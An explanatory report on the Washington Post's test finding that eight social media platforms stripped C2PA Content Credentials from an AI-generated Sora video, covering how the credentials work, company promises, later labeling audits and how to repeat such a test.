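# The Washington Post's test of whether social media platforms keep Content Credentials

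## What Content Credentials are and how an upload can remove them

Content Credentials are signed data attached to a media file to record how it was made and edited. In October 2025, The Washington Post posted one AI-generated video from OpenAI's Sora app, with its credentials attached, to eight social media platforms. The newspaper reported in *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) that all eight removed the credentials and that only YouTube told viewers anything, in a description they had to click to see.

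The technical standard for Content Credentials comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit body hosted by the Linux Foundation. The coalition dates from 2021. Its founders wanted to unify the Content Authenticity Initiative, led by Adobe, and Project Origin, led by Microsoft and the BBC, according to *Content Credentials* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and Australian, Canadian and British agencies. Use of the standard is voluntary and open to anyone. By July 2026 it had reached version 2.4 and covered the common image, audio and document formats as well as MP4 video, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026).

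### What the generator writes into the file

Suppose someone makes a short clip with an AI generator such as Sora. The generator builds a manifest, the signed block of data that holds the file's Content Credentials, and embeds it in the MP4. Under the C2PA specification (2026), every manifest has three parts: assertions, a claim and a signature.

Assertions are individual statements about the file. For this clip, one assertion would record that the generator created it and that the source was a generative model. Others might give the tool and the time. The Post's Sora file included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI".

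The one compulsory assertion holds a cryptographic hash of the content, a short string that a fixed formula computes from the file's bytes. Changing one byte changes the string, and finding a second file that gives the same string is practically impossible. In an MP4, the hash skips certain parts of the file, most importantly the manifest, which can't practically contain a hash of itself.

The claim lists the assertions and a hash of each. The signer (here OpenAI) signs the claim with a private key that only it holds. A certificate attached to the signature names the signer and supplies the public key that anyone can use to check the signature. A certificate authority vouches for the certificate. One of the assertions contains a hash of the pictures and sound, so checking the signature and hashes shows whether the claim, the assertions or the video itself has changed since signing.

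Real manifests can contain far more detail than this. Bray (2025), a software developer and photographer, extracted the full data from a photo that a friend had taken on a Leica and Bray had edited in Adobe Lightroom. He found 29 values from the camera, including the serial number of its body, as well as the exact settings of his own sharpening and exposure edits.

### How a checker validates the manifest

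A checker is software that reads the manifest and tests it against the file. Its main steps, which the specification allows in any order, are these:

1. It finds the active manifest, which is the last one if the file holds several.
2. It verifies the signature with the public key from the certificate. It also checks that the certificate was in force at the time of signing and looks for any sign that the issuer has revoked it.
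3. It recomputes the hash of each assertion and compares it with the one in the claim.
4. It recomputes the hash of the content and compares it with the one in the manifest.

If all these checks succeed, the credential is valid. It is also trusted if the signer's certificate leads back to an authority on a list that C2PA maintains. A free public website runs these checks on any file a user uploads.

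A credential can fail validation even if nobody has tampered with it. Bray tried an image from ChatGPT in September 2025 whose credential correctly identified it as AI-made but failed validation before the image was uploaded to any platform. A valid credential can also mislead, because validation establishes who signed the statements and that nobody has changed them, but not whether they are true.

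The Post called the data "tamperproof", which is easy to misread. In its explainer, C2PA prefers "tamper-evident", meaning that edits to the data can be detected. Suppose a forger edits the clip's manifest to name a camera instead of Sora. The edited assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim. If the forger also corrects the claim, OpenAI's signature fails, and the forger can't create a new OpenAI signature without the company's private key.

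C2PA's explainer answers "Yes it can" to the question of whether provenance metadata can be removed. Deleting the whole manifest leaves no signature that could fail a check, so the clip looks like the many videos that never had credentials. The public checker gives the same result for both, that it found no Content Credentials. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore advises treating a manifest as evidence when it is there and drawing no conclusion from its absence.

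### What happens to the file on upload

When the creator posts the clip, a large platform rarely serves the file it receives. Its software decodes the video into frames, scales them to several sizes for different screens and connections, recompresses each version and writes new files. The manifest can get lost in more than one way during this process.

In the most mundane case, the platform's software never copies the manifest, which is stored in the MP4 separately from the frames. A decoder extracts the pictures and sound, and an encoder writes them to a new file. Unless an engineer has written code to copy the manifest too, it is lost, so this can happen without anyone deciding to remove it. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* gives this kind of case as its example, a platform whose software does not yet support the standard.

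Copying the old manifest into the new file does not help, and is arguably worse than including no manifest. Re-encoding and resizing change the bytes, and the hash in the manifest matches only the original file. C2PA designed the hash so that even a smaller rendition of the same video fails the comparison. A checker would report a mismatch, and a viewer might conclude that someone had doctored a clip that the platform had only compressed.

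Photo and video files often contain locations or device details, so many services deliberately delete all metadata on upload, including the manifest, to protect the people who upload them. Bray, who wants the standard to succeed, still calls this arguably a good default for social media.

The Post could observe only the outcome, so which of these steps was responsible on which platform remains unknown.

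None of them makes stripping unavoidable. Under the standard, software that changes a file should add a new manifest recording its changes, as C2PA's implementation guidance explains. A platform would validate the incoming manifest, re-encode the video, compute a hash of the new file, and sign a new manifest that contains the old one as an "ingredient", C2PA's term for earlier material used in a file. Viewers could not recheck the old hash because they would not have the original bytes. The new manifest therefore includes the result of the platform's check, and viewers rely on the platform's signature to trust that result.

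This takes extra work because each size of the video has different bytes and so needs its own hash. C2PA itself warns that creating manifests is not a lightweight operation. People disagree about how much of an obstacle this is. Brendan Quinn runs the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. In *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a 2026 audit by the news outlet Indicator, he said that platforms have the talent to adopt the standard at once and "simply need the will to prioritize it".

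### Reading, preserving, labeling and inspection

Supporting Content Credentials can mean four separate things, so asking whether a platform "supports" them is too vague. A platform can read the data when a file arrives. It can preserve the data in the copy that it serves or lets users download. It can label the post with a notice that AI made or altered the content. It can also let users inspect the data to see who signed it and which tool made the clip.

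A platform can use a file's manifest to label a post and still strip the manifest from the file. The manifest is intact when the file is uploaded, so the software can read it and save "made with AI" with the post in the platform's database. The software can then pass the video to an encoder that drops the manifest. The label that viewers see later comes from the database.

YouTube's treatment of the Post's clip fits this pattern. It displayed "Altered or synthetic content" in the description, but the copy it served had lost its credentials. The Post did not establish whether the credentials or some other signal triggered the notice.

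If a platform adds a label but removes the Content Credentials, viewers have to trust the label because they can't check it. When someone downloads the clip and posts it elsewhere, neither the label nor the data goes with it, so the next platform has no credentials to read.

Platforms also label AI-generated content inconsistently. Indicator posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos to five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, at 67 percent, and Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images. These figures measure only labeling, so a platform could score 100 percent while removing the Content Credentials from every file.

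### Signals that do not depend on the manifest

Generators can mark their output in other ways, and some of these marks survive an upload that destroys the manifest.

The simplest marker is Digital Source Type, a metadata tag that the IPTC defines and that takes one of a fixed set of values. The value "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" means that a generative model made the whole item, and "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia" means that AI made part of it, as when a phone's editing tool erases a passer-by and fills in the background. The tag can sit inside a manifest, where the signature protects it, or unprotected in a file's ordinary metadata. Some files have only the unprotected version. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labeling under EU law, reports that an image generated for the study with Meta's AI tool had the tag but no Content Credentials. The tag is easy to write and read, but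 it is a weak fallback because anyone can edit it without leaving a trace, and the same cleaning that removes a manifest also removes the tag.

An invisible watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels or sound that software can detect but people cannot notice. It is sturdier than Content Credentials because it is part of the picture or sound and passes through the encoder with it. The best known is Google DeepMind's SynthID, which OpenAI has also adopted, and a ChatGPT image in the same study contained both SynthID and Content Credentials. C2PA says watermarks are built to survive even screenshots and re-recording. However, when the European Broadcasting Union reviewed detectors (EBU, 2026), SynthID's detector missed a Google image after someone photographed it on a screen. The EBU warned that heavy compression or filters can also defeat the detector. A watermark also holds very little data,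 often only that a certain company's tools made the item.

A third approach uses the watermark to find a stored copy of the manifest. The generator puts the same identifier in the watermark and the manifest, and stores a copy of the signed manifest online. It can also compute a fingerprint, a numerical summary of how the content looks or sounds, which stays roughly the same after compression. If an upload strips the manifest from the file, the Content Authenticity Initiative explains, software can recover it by reading the watermark or recomputing the fingerprint and looking up the stored copy. C2PA calls this combination Durable Content Credentials.

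A recovered manifest is somewhat less reliable than an embedded one. Its content hash describes the original file and will not match the re-encoded copy, so the link between the manifest and the copy depends on a watermark, which people can sometimes remove or fake, or on a fingerprint match, which is probabilistic. Recovery also works only if somebody stored the manifest where the viewer's software can search.

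Hidden markers help the public only if people can run the detectors. When the Post did its test, OpenAI kept its detector for Sora's hidden markers in-house, and Google had not opened its SynthID detector to general users. Access has widened a good deal since then. The EBU's overview, which covers developments through the summer of 2026, lists four detectors that anyone can try.

| Detector | What it looks for | Known limits |
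|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID detector, in Gemini, Chrome and Search | SynthID in images, audio and video from Google tools; Gemini also checks Content Credentials | Strong compression or editing can hide the signal; 100 MB per file |
| OpenAI's verify tool | SynthID and Content Credentials in images and audio from OpenAI tools | Does not accept video; misses items older than the watermark |
| Meta's AI identification tool | Meta's own watermark, Content Seal, in images, audio and video | Reuters found that it missed some of Meta's own images after cropping; 50 MB for video |
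| TikTok's detector (preview) | Content Credentials and watermarks in images and video from ByteDance tools | Weak or missing signals; 20 MB for images, 100 MB for video |

Each of the four detectors mainly recognizes its own company's output, so a viewer who doesn't know where a clip came from has to try them one by one. Even four negative results would not show that the clip was filmed with a camera. Nvidia's detector instead looks for statistical traces of AI generation, whichever tool was used. It is meant for newsrooms and moderators. Everyone else can use only a demo, which gave the EBU mixed results.

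The Post used video from OpenAI in its test. The company's public tool does not accept video files, so a person who finds a clip stripped of its Content Credentials cannot check it there directly. Journalists have been trying screenshots of single frames instead.

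## What the companies promised and what the Post found

All eight platforms removed the Content Credentials from the Post's clip, but the companies behind them had not all promised the same thing. Some had promised to attach credentials to content made by their own AI generators. Some had promised to label AI content that users post, though a few of those promises covered only images. Several companies belonged to C2PA, but membership alone does not commit a company to label or preserve anything.

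### Two joint pledges

The oldest promise dates from July 21, 2023, when seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fifth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) was to develop "robust provenance, watermarking, or both" for AI-generated sound and images. A company could keep that promise by using an invisible watermark without Content Credentials. The companies also agreed to develop tools for checking whether their own systems had made a given item, but they did not specify who could use them.

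Three of the seven companies own platforms that the Post later tested: Google owns YouTube, Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and Microsoft owns LinkedIn. But the commitment covers only what a company's own generators produce, so a platform would not break it by removing Content Credentials from a Sora video that somebody uploaded. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight without detailing who would audit the companies or hold them accountable, according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report. By October 2025, Mantzarlis (2025) was calling the commitments "now-defunct" in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*.

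A second pledge, on AI in elections, related more directly to the platforms' work. Companies announced it at the Munich Security Conference on February 16, 2024. The 20 original signers included Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Snap, TikTok and X, according to *Global*, a bulletin from the law firm Baker McKenzie. Those six companies run seven of the eight platforms the Post tested, all except Pinterest. The pledge later grew to 27 signers.

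Under the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), signers would attach provenance signals to content "where appropriate and technically feasible". Platforms would also try to detect deceptive election content, and their methods "might include" reading the identifiers that AI companies put in their files. The accord names C2PA's standard as an example of such technology.

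Those phrases give signers a lot of discretion. The accord also covers only convincing fakes of candidates, election officials and other key figures in an election, plus false information about when, where and how to vote. Its commitments ran "through 2024", so a platform that ignored a Sora clip in October 2025 was not breaking it. Still, the accord seems to be the closest Snap or X came to promising anything about provenance.

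### What each platform said about its own service

TikTok made the fullest promise. In *Partnering with our industry to advance AI transparency and literacy* (May 9, 2024), it announced that it would read the Content Credentials in uploaded files and use them to label AI-generated content automatically, starting that day with images and videos, with audio to follow.

TikTok also said that in the coming months it would attach Content Credentials to "TikTok content" and that they would stay on the file when someone downloaded it. No other platform in the test appears to have said anything similar about downloads. It is unclear which content TikTok meant. The company said the data would help people identify AI content "that was made on TikTok", which suggests the output of its own tools rather than clips uploaded from elsewhere.

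LinkedIn began adding a C2PA tag to posts the same month. Social Media Today described the tag at launch as a feature for images, but by September LinkedIn explicitly included video. It wrote in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update*, where signers of the Munich accord reported on their work, that a "Cr" icon appears "on images and videos that contain C2PA metadata". It said members could click the icon to see the item's source and history and whether AI had created or edited it. LinkedIn was thus claiming to offer both a label and a way to inspect the data, and wrote as if both already worked. Kahn (2024), in *Labeling AI-generated content is not as easy as it seems*, pointed to a case study of the trouble LinkedIn had deciding how to show the data to its members.

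In May 2024, Meta started labeling images from other companies' generators when it detected "industry-shared signals" in them. For photorealistic video and realistic audio, it relied on users, who had to declare that what they posted was AI-made. Meta's later *Labeling AI Content* also says that the "AI info" label is triggered by industry-standard indicators in images or by users' disclosure.

Pinterest's promise came last, on April 30, 2025, and was narrower still. Pinterest said in *Introducing Gen AI Labels* (2025) that it would show the words "AI modified" on an image when a user opened it in close-up. It would identify such images by their metadata and with classifiers, software that estimates from the picture itself whether AI made it. The announcement does not mention video.

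The Post reported that Pinterest had promised to use Content Credentials for these labels, but Pinterest's own wording doesn't quite support that. Its announcement refers only to "metadata", and the help text quoted in ETCentric's *Pinterest AI Labeling Policy Unveiled as Q4 Earnings Top $1B* refers to the IPTC's photo metadata standard. A platform can read IPTC metadata without reading a Content Credentials manifest.

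Google promised little. In its September 2024 progress report, it said it was "actively exploring" ways to bring Content Credentials into its products, including YouTube. That month, Adobe (2024) described the YouTube plan as a way to tell viewers when a video was captured with a camera, which is close to the opposite of an AI label. For AI content, YouTube relied on creators, who had to disclose realistic synthetic video. YouTube then added a label to the description, and election-related videos also got a more prominent label on the player.

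Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had seats on C2PA's steering committee at the time of the test. Microsoft was one of the founders, and Google joined the committee in February 2024, OpenAI in May and Meta in September. TikTok was an ordinary member, as Twitter had been until Elon Musk bought it and renamed it X. The Post found no sign that Snapchat had any tie to Content Credentials.

### One clip on eight platforms

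The Post's journalists generated a video with Sora, which OpenAI had released as an app on September 30, 2025. They then confirmed that the file carried Content Credentials that named Sora and OpenAI and identified the clip as AI-made. The check mattered because a file can lose its credentials before it reaches any platform. Mantzarlis found in his own testing that just saving an AI video to his laptop and uploading it elsewhere could remove the metadata.

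The journalists then posted the same clip to all eight platforms using the default posting settings. On each platform, they looked for any notice telling viewers that the video was not real and checked whether the Content Credentials were still attached to the video or available to users in some other way.

TikTok, Meta and YouTube all told users to declare realistic AI video themselves, but a person who leaves the default settings alone presumably declares nothing. Because the Post used those settings, it was testing what the platforms do on their own when an uploader doesn't disclose AI use. That is the situation that matters with a deceptive clip, but it also means that Meta's system for video, which depended on the uploader's honesty, could not have worked in this test.

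| Platform | C2PA role in October 2025 | Promise on AI video | Label shown | Data preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Owner Meta on steering committee | Label if the uploader discloses; automatic labels for images only | None | No |
| Instagram | Owner Meta on steering committee | Same as Facebook | None | No |
| LinkedIn | Owner Microsoft on steering committee | "Cr" icon on videos with Content Credentials | None | No |
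| Pinterest | None reported | None; labels for images only | None | No |
| Snapchat | None evident | None found | None | No |
| TikTok | General member | Automatic label on videos with Content Credentials | None | No |
| X | None; Twitter was once a member | None found | None | No |
| YouTube | Owner Google on steering committee | Label if the creator discloses; Content Credentials under study | "Altered or synthetic content", in the description | No |

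YouTube's notice was easy to miss because viewers had to open the description to see it, and it did not mention AI. Placement matters because labels can work. Arosha Bandara of Britain's Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo found that labeling content as AI-generated effectively informed people that it was fake, the Post reported.

The notice may well have come from the Content Credentials. According to a YouTube help page, the company adds such a disclosure when a creator declares the content or uses YouTube's own AI tools, when YouTube acts to protect viewers from harm, or when the file contains valid Content Credentials showing that AI made the entire video. The Post's clip fits the last case best. But the available copy of the page dates from March 2026, so YouTube may have added that rule after the test.

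### The platforms against their own promises

TikTok did worst. It had promised 17 months earlier to automatically label exactly this kind of file. At the time, it warned that the number of labels might grow slowly, because a file "needs to have the Content Credentials metadata" before TikTok can recognize it. The Post's clip had the metadata and still got no label. The failure does not appear to be isolated, since Indicator's first audit found that the only AI videos TikTok labeled were those from its own AI tool. TikTok may also have broken a promise by stripping the data, but not if the phrase "TikTok content" in that promise meant only content made with TikTok's tools.

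When TikTok later joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, C2PA (2026) praised the company's "early and scaled implementation" and credited it with labeling more than 3 billion items as AI-generated. That total combines Content Credentials with invisible watermarks and labels that creators add themselves, so readers can't tell from it how often TikTok acts on the credentials in a video from another company's generator.

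A year before the test, LinkedIn had described the Content Credentials icon on videos as a working feature, but the Post found neither an icon nor any other way to reach the data. LinkedIn declined to comment on the record, so it is unclear whether the feature had ever worked reliably for video or whether something about the test file kept it from working. LinkedIn later improved. In Indicator's March 2026 audit, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labeled every image and video from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*.

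Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest broke no specific promise by leaving the video unlabeled. Meta had limited automatic labels to images, and Pinterest had promised labels only on images.

Snapchat and X had promised so little that the Post could hardly find them breaking a promise. This is a weakness of judging companies by their own promises, because a company that made none would pass. Viewers on X were still no better informed than viewers on TikTok.

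YouTube did more than Google had clearly promised by October 2025, at least if the uploader made no disclosure. The label's weak placement was intentional, because Google had already said it would put labels on ordinary videos in the description.

With the possible exception of TikTok, no platform had said it would preserve Content Credentials on videos that users upload from elsewhere. The Post's finding that all eight platforms removed the data is therefore strong evidence that the system was not working as C2PA designed it, but weaker evidence that the companies broke promises. They had mostly talked about what viewers would see, and a platform can show that information from its own database even after removing it from the video.

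A missing label does not prove that a platform ignored the credentials, either. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity and helped drive C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but that "it is sometimes used for internal purposes and not displayed to users". The Post could not have seen this internal use from outside, and it makes no difference to someone watching the clip.

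Only Google gave the Post a substantive answer. Christa Muldoon, a Google spokesperson, called Content Credentials one part of the company's efforts to explain to people where content comes from. She said adoption would be slow and that Google was still working on it. Meta, OpenAI, Snapchat, TikTok and X did not reply, and LinkedIn and Pinterest declined to comment on the record.

Andrew Jenks, then C2PA's executive chair, said that people need to be able to find out how an item was made and with which tools, and that the industry had to keep improving its methods. In the remarks the Post printed, he did not criticize any platform by name. Three companies that owned tested platforms were on C2PA's steering committee.

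### OpenAI's measures for Sora

OpenAI promised to attach credentials to Sora videos. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), published the day the app was released, it wrote that "All Sora videos also embed C2PA metadata" and called this an industry-standard signature. It also promised a visible watermark on every video "at launch" and said its internal search tools could trace a clip back to Sora with high accuracy.

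OpenAI kept its promise for the test clip, which had its credentials when the Post checked. The Post disclosed in the article that it has a content partnership with OpenAI. The article is still critical of the company and lists several gaps in its safeguards.

The most serious gap was in the version of Sora that OpenAI offered software developers to build into their own products. The Post found that it added neither the visible watermark nor Content Credentials, so even a platform that followed the standard would have no credentials to read. This is consistent with OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, a technical document on the model's safety, which commits the company to C2PA metadata on all items from its "first-party" products, meaning its own app and website. But the launch statement had no such limit, and most people would take "all Sora videos" to include the ones that developers made.

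OpenAI may not have kept even the narrower promise to attach the metadata to every video. A user of the online forum LessWrong tested Sora 2 videos and concluded in *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly* that the company's statement about all videos was false. The Post's clip shows that some Sora videos carried the metadata, but not whether all did.

The visible watermark was also easy to avoid. OpenAI's own documentation allowed subscribers to its "pro" plan, which cost $200 a month, to download some videos without it. Other people could remove it using tutorials that appeared on YouTube, Reddit and TikTok within a week of the release, according to Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025), and the Post found online services that removed it. OpenAI's original promise included the words "at launch", which suggested that the watermark might not last on every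 video. By March 2026, in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), OpenAI promised it only on "many outputs".

OpenAI's internal search tools could have helped identify a clip that had lost both its watermark and its credentials, but only OpenAI could use them. The Post described the tools as a detector for hidden markers. OpenAI calls them "reverse-image and audio search", which sounds more like matching a clip against Sora's past output.

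Sora has been unavailable since April 26, 2026, according to notices on both of OpenAI's safety statements, so anyone repeating the test with a new clip will need a different generator.

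## How to test a platform and read the result

Anyone with an AI generator, a free checker and an account on each platform can repeat the Post's test. The main risk is blaming a platform for the tester's own mistake. If a clip loses its Content Credentials on the tester's laptop, the uploaded version will have no label and no credentials, the same result the Post found on seven of the eight platforms it tested.

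### Choosing the test file

The AI tool used to make a test file determines which signals a platform could read. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, researchers at Maastricht University and the University of St. Gallen made 17 images and videos with ten AI tools in September 2026 and inspected every file before posting it. Files from Adobe, CapCut, Gemini, Grok, OpenAI and Runway had Content Credentials that the public checker could read. Luma's files had only a visible watermark, so posting one and seeing no label would not show how the platform treats Content Credentials.

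OpenAI warns that even among its own tools, credential coverage can vary by product, model, export path and file type. The developer version of Sora added no credentials when the Post checked it, but the September researchers got a video with credentials from the sora-2 model in OpenAI's developer playground. They made it months after the Sora app had closed, so a tester in September 2026 could still get a clip close to the Post's.

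Extra signals create the opposite problem, because a tester may wrongly credit a label to the Content Credentials. For instance, a platform that labels a ChatGPT image could be reading the image's SynthID watermark instead. YouTube labeled Luma's video although the researchers had found no machine-readable signal in it, possibly because YouTube had introduced its own detection system in May. To check for this, a tester can also post a copy of the clip with the manifest deleted. If both copies get a label, the platform is probably relying on something other than the Content Credentials.

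The choice between image and video can affect the result. Several companies made promises only about images, and platforms may process the two with different software. In the September test, TikTok labeled a video from Adobe's generator and one from Kling AI, but not an image from either. Someone who had posted only the images would have concluded that TikTok didn't label content from either tool.

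### Saving and uploading it

Mantzarlis found that saving a video to a laptop can remove its metadata, and so can cropping it. A check made right after generation is therefore not enough. The tester has to run the checker on the exact file to be uploaded, as the last step before posting.

Sometimes the file has no credentials even at that point. In *C2PA not working on ChatGPT Images*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the user Hamza_Javed reported that the checker found none on images that should have had them. The reply said that OpenAI might not have covered all images yet, the download might have dropped the data, or something later might have stripped it. If those images had been used in a test, every platform would have appeared to remove credentials.

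The September researchers used four checking tools: a general metadata viewer, the public Content Credentials site, OpenAI's tool and Google's SynthID check in Gemini. The Content Credentials site returned an error on Kling AI's files, which doesn't show that the files had no credentials.

Detectors from AI companies are useful as a second check, but they are a poor substitute for the public site. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organization WITNESS looked for such tools at thirteen companies and found them at only six. Only one of the six companies had a detector that correctly identified all the images from its own generator.

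The device used for uploading can also change the result. In its March 2026 audit, Indicator found that whether a post got a label depended on how the content was made, which device uploaded it and which platform received it. One plausible reason is that a phone may convert or compress a file before sending it, so the platform never receives the manifest. The same file would then get a label when uploaded from a computer but not from a phone. A tester who posts to TikTok from a phone and to LinkedIn from a laptop can't tell whether the platform or the device caused a difference in the results.

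Testers should leave the account's switch for declaring AI content off, as it was under the Post's default settings. If a tester turns it on by accident, TikTok shows "Creator labeled as AI-generated", which reveals the mistake. X shows "Made with AI" whether the creator or the platform added the label, so the tester would wrongly conclude that the platform had added it. The caption should not mention AI either, because the September researchers suspected that such words might influence a platform's detection.

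Leaving the switch off is a fair test only of platforms that offer automatic labels. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of 40 platforms' written policies, found that 13 said they would label AI content automatically when users failed to disclose it, or even when users weren't required to.

A platform may take a while to process a post, so the result can depend on when it is checked. The September researchers waited 24 hours before recording the result. The Post didn't report how long it waited, so it could have missed a label that appeared the next day. The test date also belongs in the write-up because platforms' rules keep changing. On December 2, 2026, for example, Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, reported that Instagram was putting more of the responsibility on creators.

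### Deciding what counts as a label

Before posting anything, the tester should decide whether to count labels that viewers must click to see, because the score can depend heavily on it. YouTube and Instagram put some notices only in a post's description, one or two clicks away. The September researchers counted 14 labels on 17 Instagram uploads, but their results mark six of the 14 differently, apparently because the notice was only in the description. Counting only the labels people see without clicking would cut Instagram's score from 82 percent to 47 percent.

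It is safer to record three outcomes: a label in plain view, a notice behind a click, and nothing. YouTube's treatment of the Post's clip would count as the second. A visible watermark that the generator burned into the picture is not any of these, because the platform did not add it.

Labels can also appear in a platform's phone app but not on its website. *Drowning in AI Slop* reports that an earlier audit by the research group AI Forensics found Instagram's labels missing from its web version in 2025, and that they were there by August 2026. A tester who looked only in a browser in 2025 would have scored Instagram at zero, however well its system worked. Checking from a second account also makes sense, because the uploader may see a post differently from other users.

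### Checking the copy that the platform serves

A platform can hold several copies of one upload, and they may contain different data. The IPTC was testing for this long before Content Credentials existed. For its *Social Media Sites Photo Metadata Test Results 2019* (2019), members uploaded a photo with known values in many metadata fields, then separately checked which values the site displayed, which remained in a copy saved through the browser, and which remained in a copy from the site's download button.

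On Flickr, the browser's copy had lost its XMP metadata, the block where Meta AI now puts the Digital Source Type tag, but the download button returned the original file. The separate checks were worthwhile because either one alone would have given a misleading result.

Video is harder to test because many services don't let viewers save it. The September researchers could download videos through the ordinary interface only on Instagram and TikTok. On YouTube they used the creator's own account tools, and the copy a creator downloads may not be the one viewers receive. A screen recording doesn't work for this test because it is a new file that never had the original's credentials.

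Content Credentials on a downloaded copy may have been added by the platform rather than preserved from the original. In the September downloads, most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own detectors could find. But TikTok consistently attached new Content Credentials recording its own AI label, and YouTube's downloads sometimes had C2PA data too. The tester therefore has to open the manifest and check who signed it. If a platform has preserved the credentials on an OpenAI clip, OpenAI's original manifest will still be there, perhaps as an ingredient inside the platform's new one. If only TikTok's manifest remains, the viewer has to rely on TikTok's label.

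### Two audits by Indicator and a later one

Indicator's audits used far more files than the Post's test, but they measured only labeling. For the first audit, published in October 2025, Indicator shared 516 posts with AI-made images and videos over three weeks on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled 169 (about 33 percent). Pinterest did best, at 55 percent. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, which poor coordination between companies doesn't easily explain. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said that AI labeling was a work in progress.

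In the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator's Alexios Mantzarlis posted files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools to the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labeled 67 percent of the files, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled the smallest share and was the only platform that had not improved since October. Indicator also found that Google had become more consistent about attaching Content Credentials, which may explain some of the platforms' improvement.

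Indicator had listed no third audit of platforms by late November 2026. The closest successor is the September test in *Drowning in AI Slop*, which found labels on 36 of 59 uploads, or 61 percent, across Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The three totals don't form a trend from 33 to 61 percent, because the September test used a different set of generators, added X, and left out LinkedIn and Pinterest.

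Indicator's figures also can't show whether platforms have stopped stripping credentials. Nor do they show how many platforms read credentials, because some use them internally without displaying them, as Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator. He expected more platforms to start displaying the data in the months after October 2025. The higher scores in March are consistent with his prediction, but they don't show how much of the change came from platforms that were already reading the data.

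### Why the platforms missed different files

The March scores are easier to understand when broken down by generator. IPTC concluded from the results that the platforms were checking for different signals. OpenAI and Google put the Digital Source Type value inside a Content Credentials manifest, while Meta AI put it in the file's ordinary photo metadata, with no manifest.

LinkedIn read Content Credentials but not the ordinary tag. It recognized every image from OpenAI and Google but none from Meta. Instagram seemed to read only the ordinary tag, so it recognized some of Meta's images but did not use the Content Credentials in OpenAI's and Google's files. TikTok and YouTube also missed images that had only the ordinary tag.

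Pinterest was the only platform that seemed to look for both signals, but it still did not label Google's files. OpenAI and Google were using different versions of the C2PA specification, and Google's manifests recorded the AI origin in a more complex form. Pinterest's software could interpret only OpenAI's simpler form. A tester would have seen no label on the post, even though the file had Content Credentials and Pinterest reads them, and nothing on the screen would have explained why.

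IPTC proposes that generators write the value in both places. That would have helped Pinterest with Google's images and Instagram with images from every generator, but it doesn't help when a file has lost all its metadata.

By September the pattern had changed but was still uneven. The public checker could read the Content Credentials in all five videos in this table. "Yes" includes notices that were apparently only in the description.

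| Generator of the video | Instagram | TikTok | X | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| CapCut | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grok | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Instagram, which had seemed to ignore Content Credentials in March, labeled all five. The Gemini clip also had a SynthID watermark and a visible one, which may partly explain why it was labeled. TikTok missed only the OpenAI video, so it did read Content Credentials on videos, but not reliably.

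### How much one clip can show

The Post used one clip per platform. If platforms labeled files at random, one clip would be very weak evidence about each platform, because a platform that labels 67 percent of AI content would miss any given item a third of the time.

Suppose a platform labels a share p of all items, and each item's result is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no labels in n trials is then (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5 percent, or 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After one unlabeled item, the bound is 95 percent, which rules out almost nothing. After ten, it is about 26 percent. A tester would need 59 unlabeled items in a row to get the bound below 5 percent.

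The Post's results are much stronger taken together than individually. If each of the seven platforms that showed no label had been labeling a random two thirds of AI videos, the chance of all seven failing to label the clip would have been (1/3)^7, or about 1 in 2,200. But all seven tests used the same file, so something odd about that file could have caused all seven failures.

The assumption of randomness is also wrong, and this matters more than the arithmetic. In March, LinkedIn labeled every file from OpenAI and one other generator, and none from Meta. That gives an overall rate of about 67 percent if each generator supplied about the same number of files, but it doesn't mean each file had a 67 percent chance of being labeled. Indicator said the failures it found "were not random", even though the process felt like a slot machine.

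When software follows fixed rules, one upload is strong evidence of how a platform handles files of exactly the same type. If TikTok's code can't interpret the manifest in one OpenAI video, it will probably fail on the next one too, so ten such uploads provide little more evidence than one and don't justify the 26 percent bound. The same upload provides almost no evidence about a Google image, which may have a different manifest and go through different code. A tester with time for ten uploads per platform learns more from ten types of file than from ten copies of one type. A second upload of each is still worthwhile, since companies often switch on a new feature for only some accounts at first.

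For the same reason, the Post's finding on stripping is more reliable than its finding on labels. A platform that re-encodes video does so with nearly every clip, whichever company generated it. One MP4 that comes back without its manifest is therefore decent evidence of how the platform treated MP4s that week, though not of how it treats photos.

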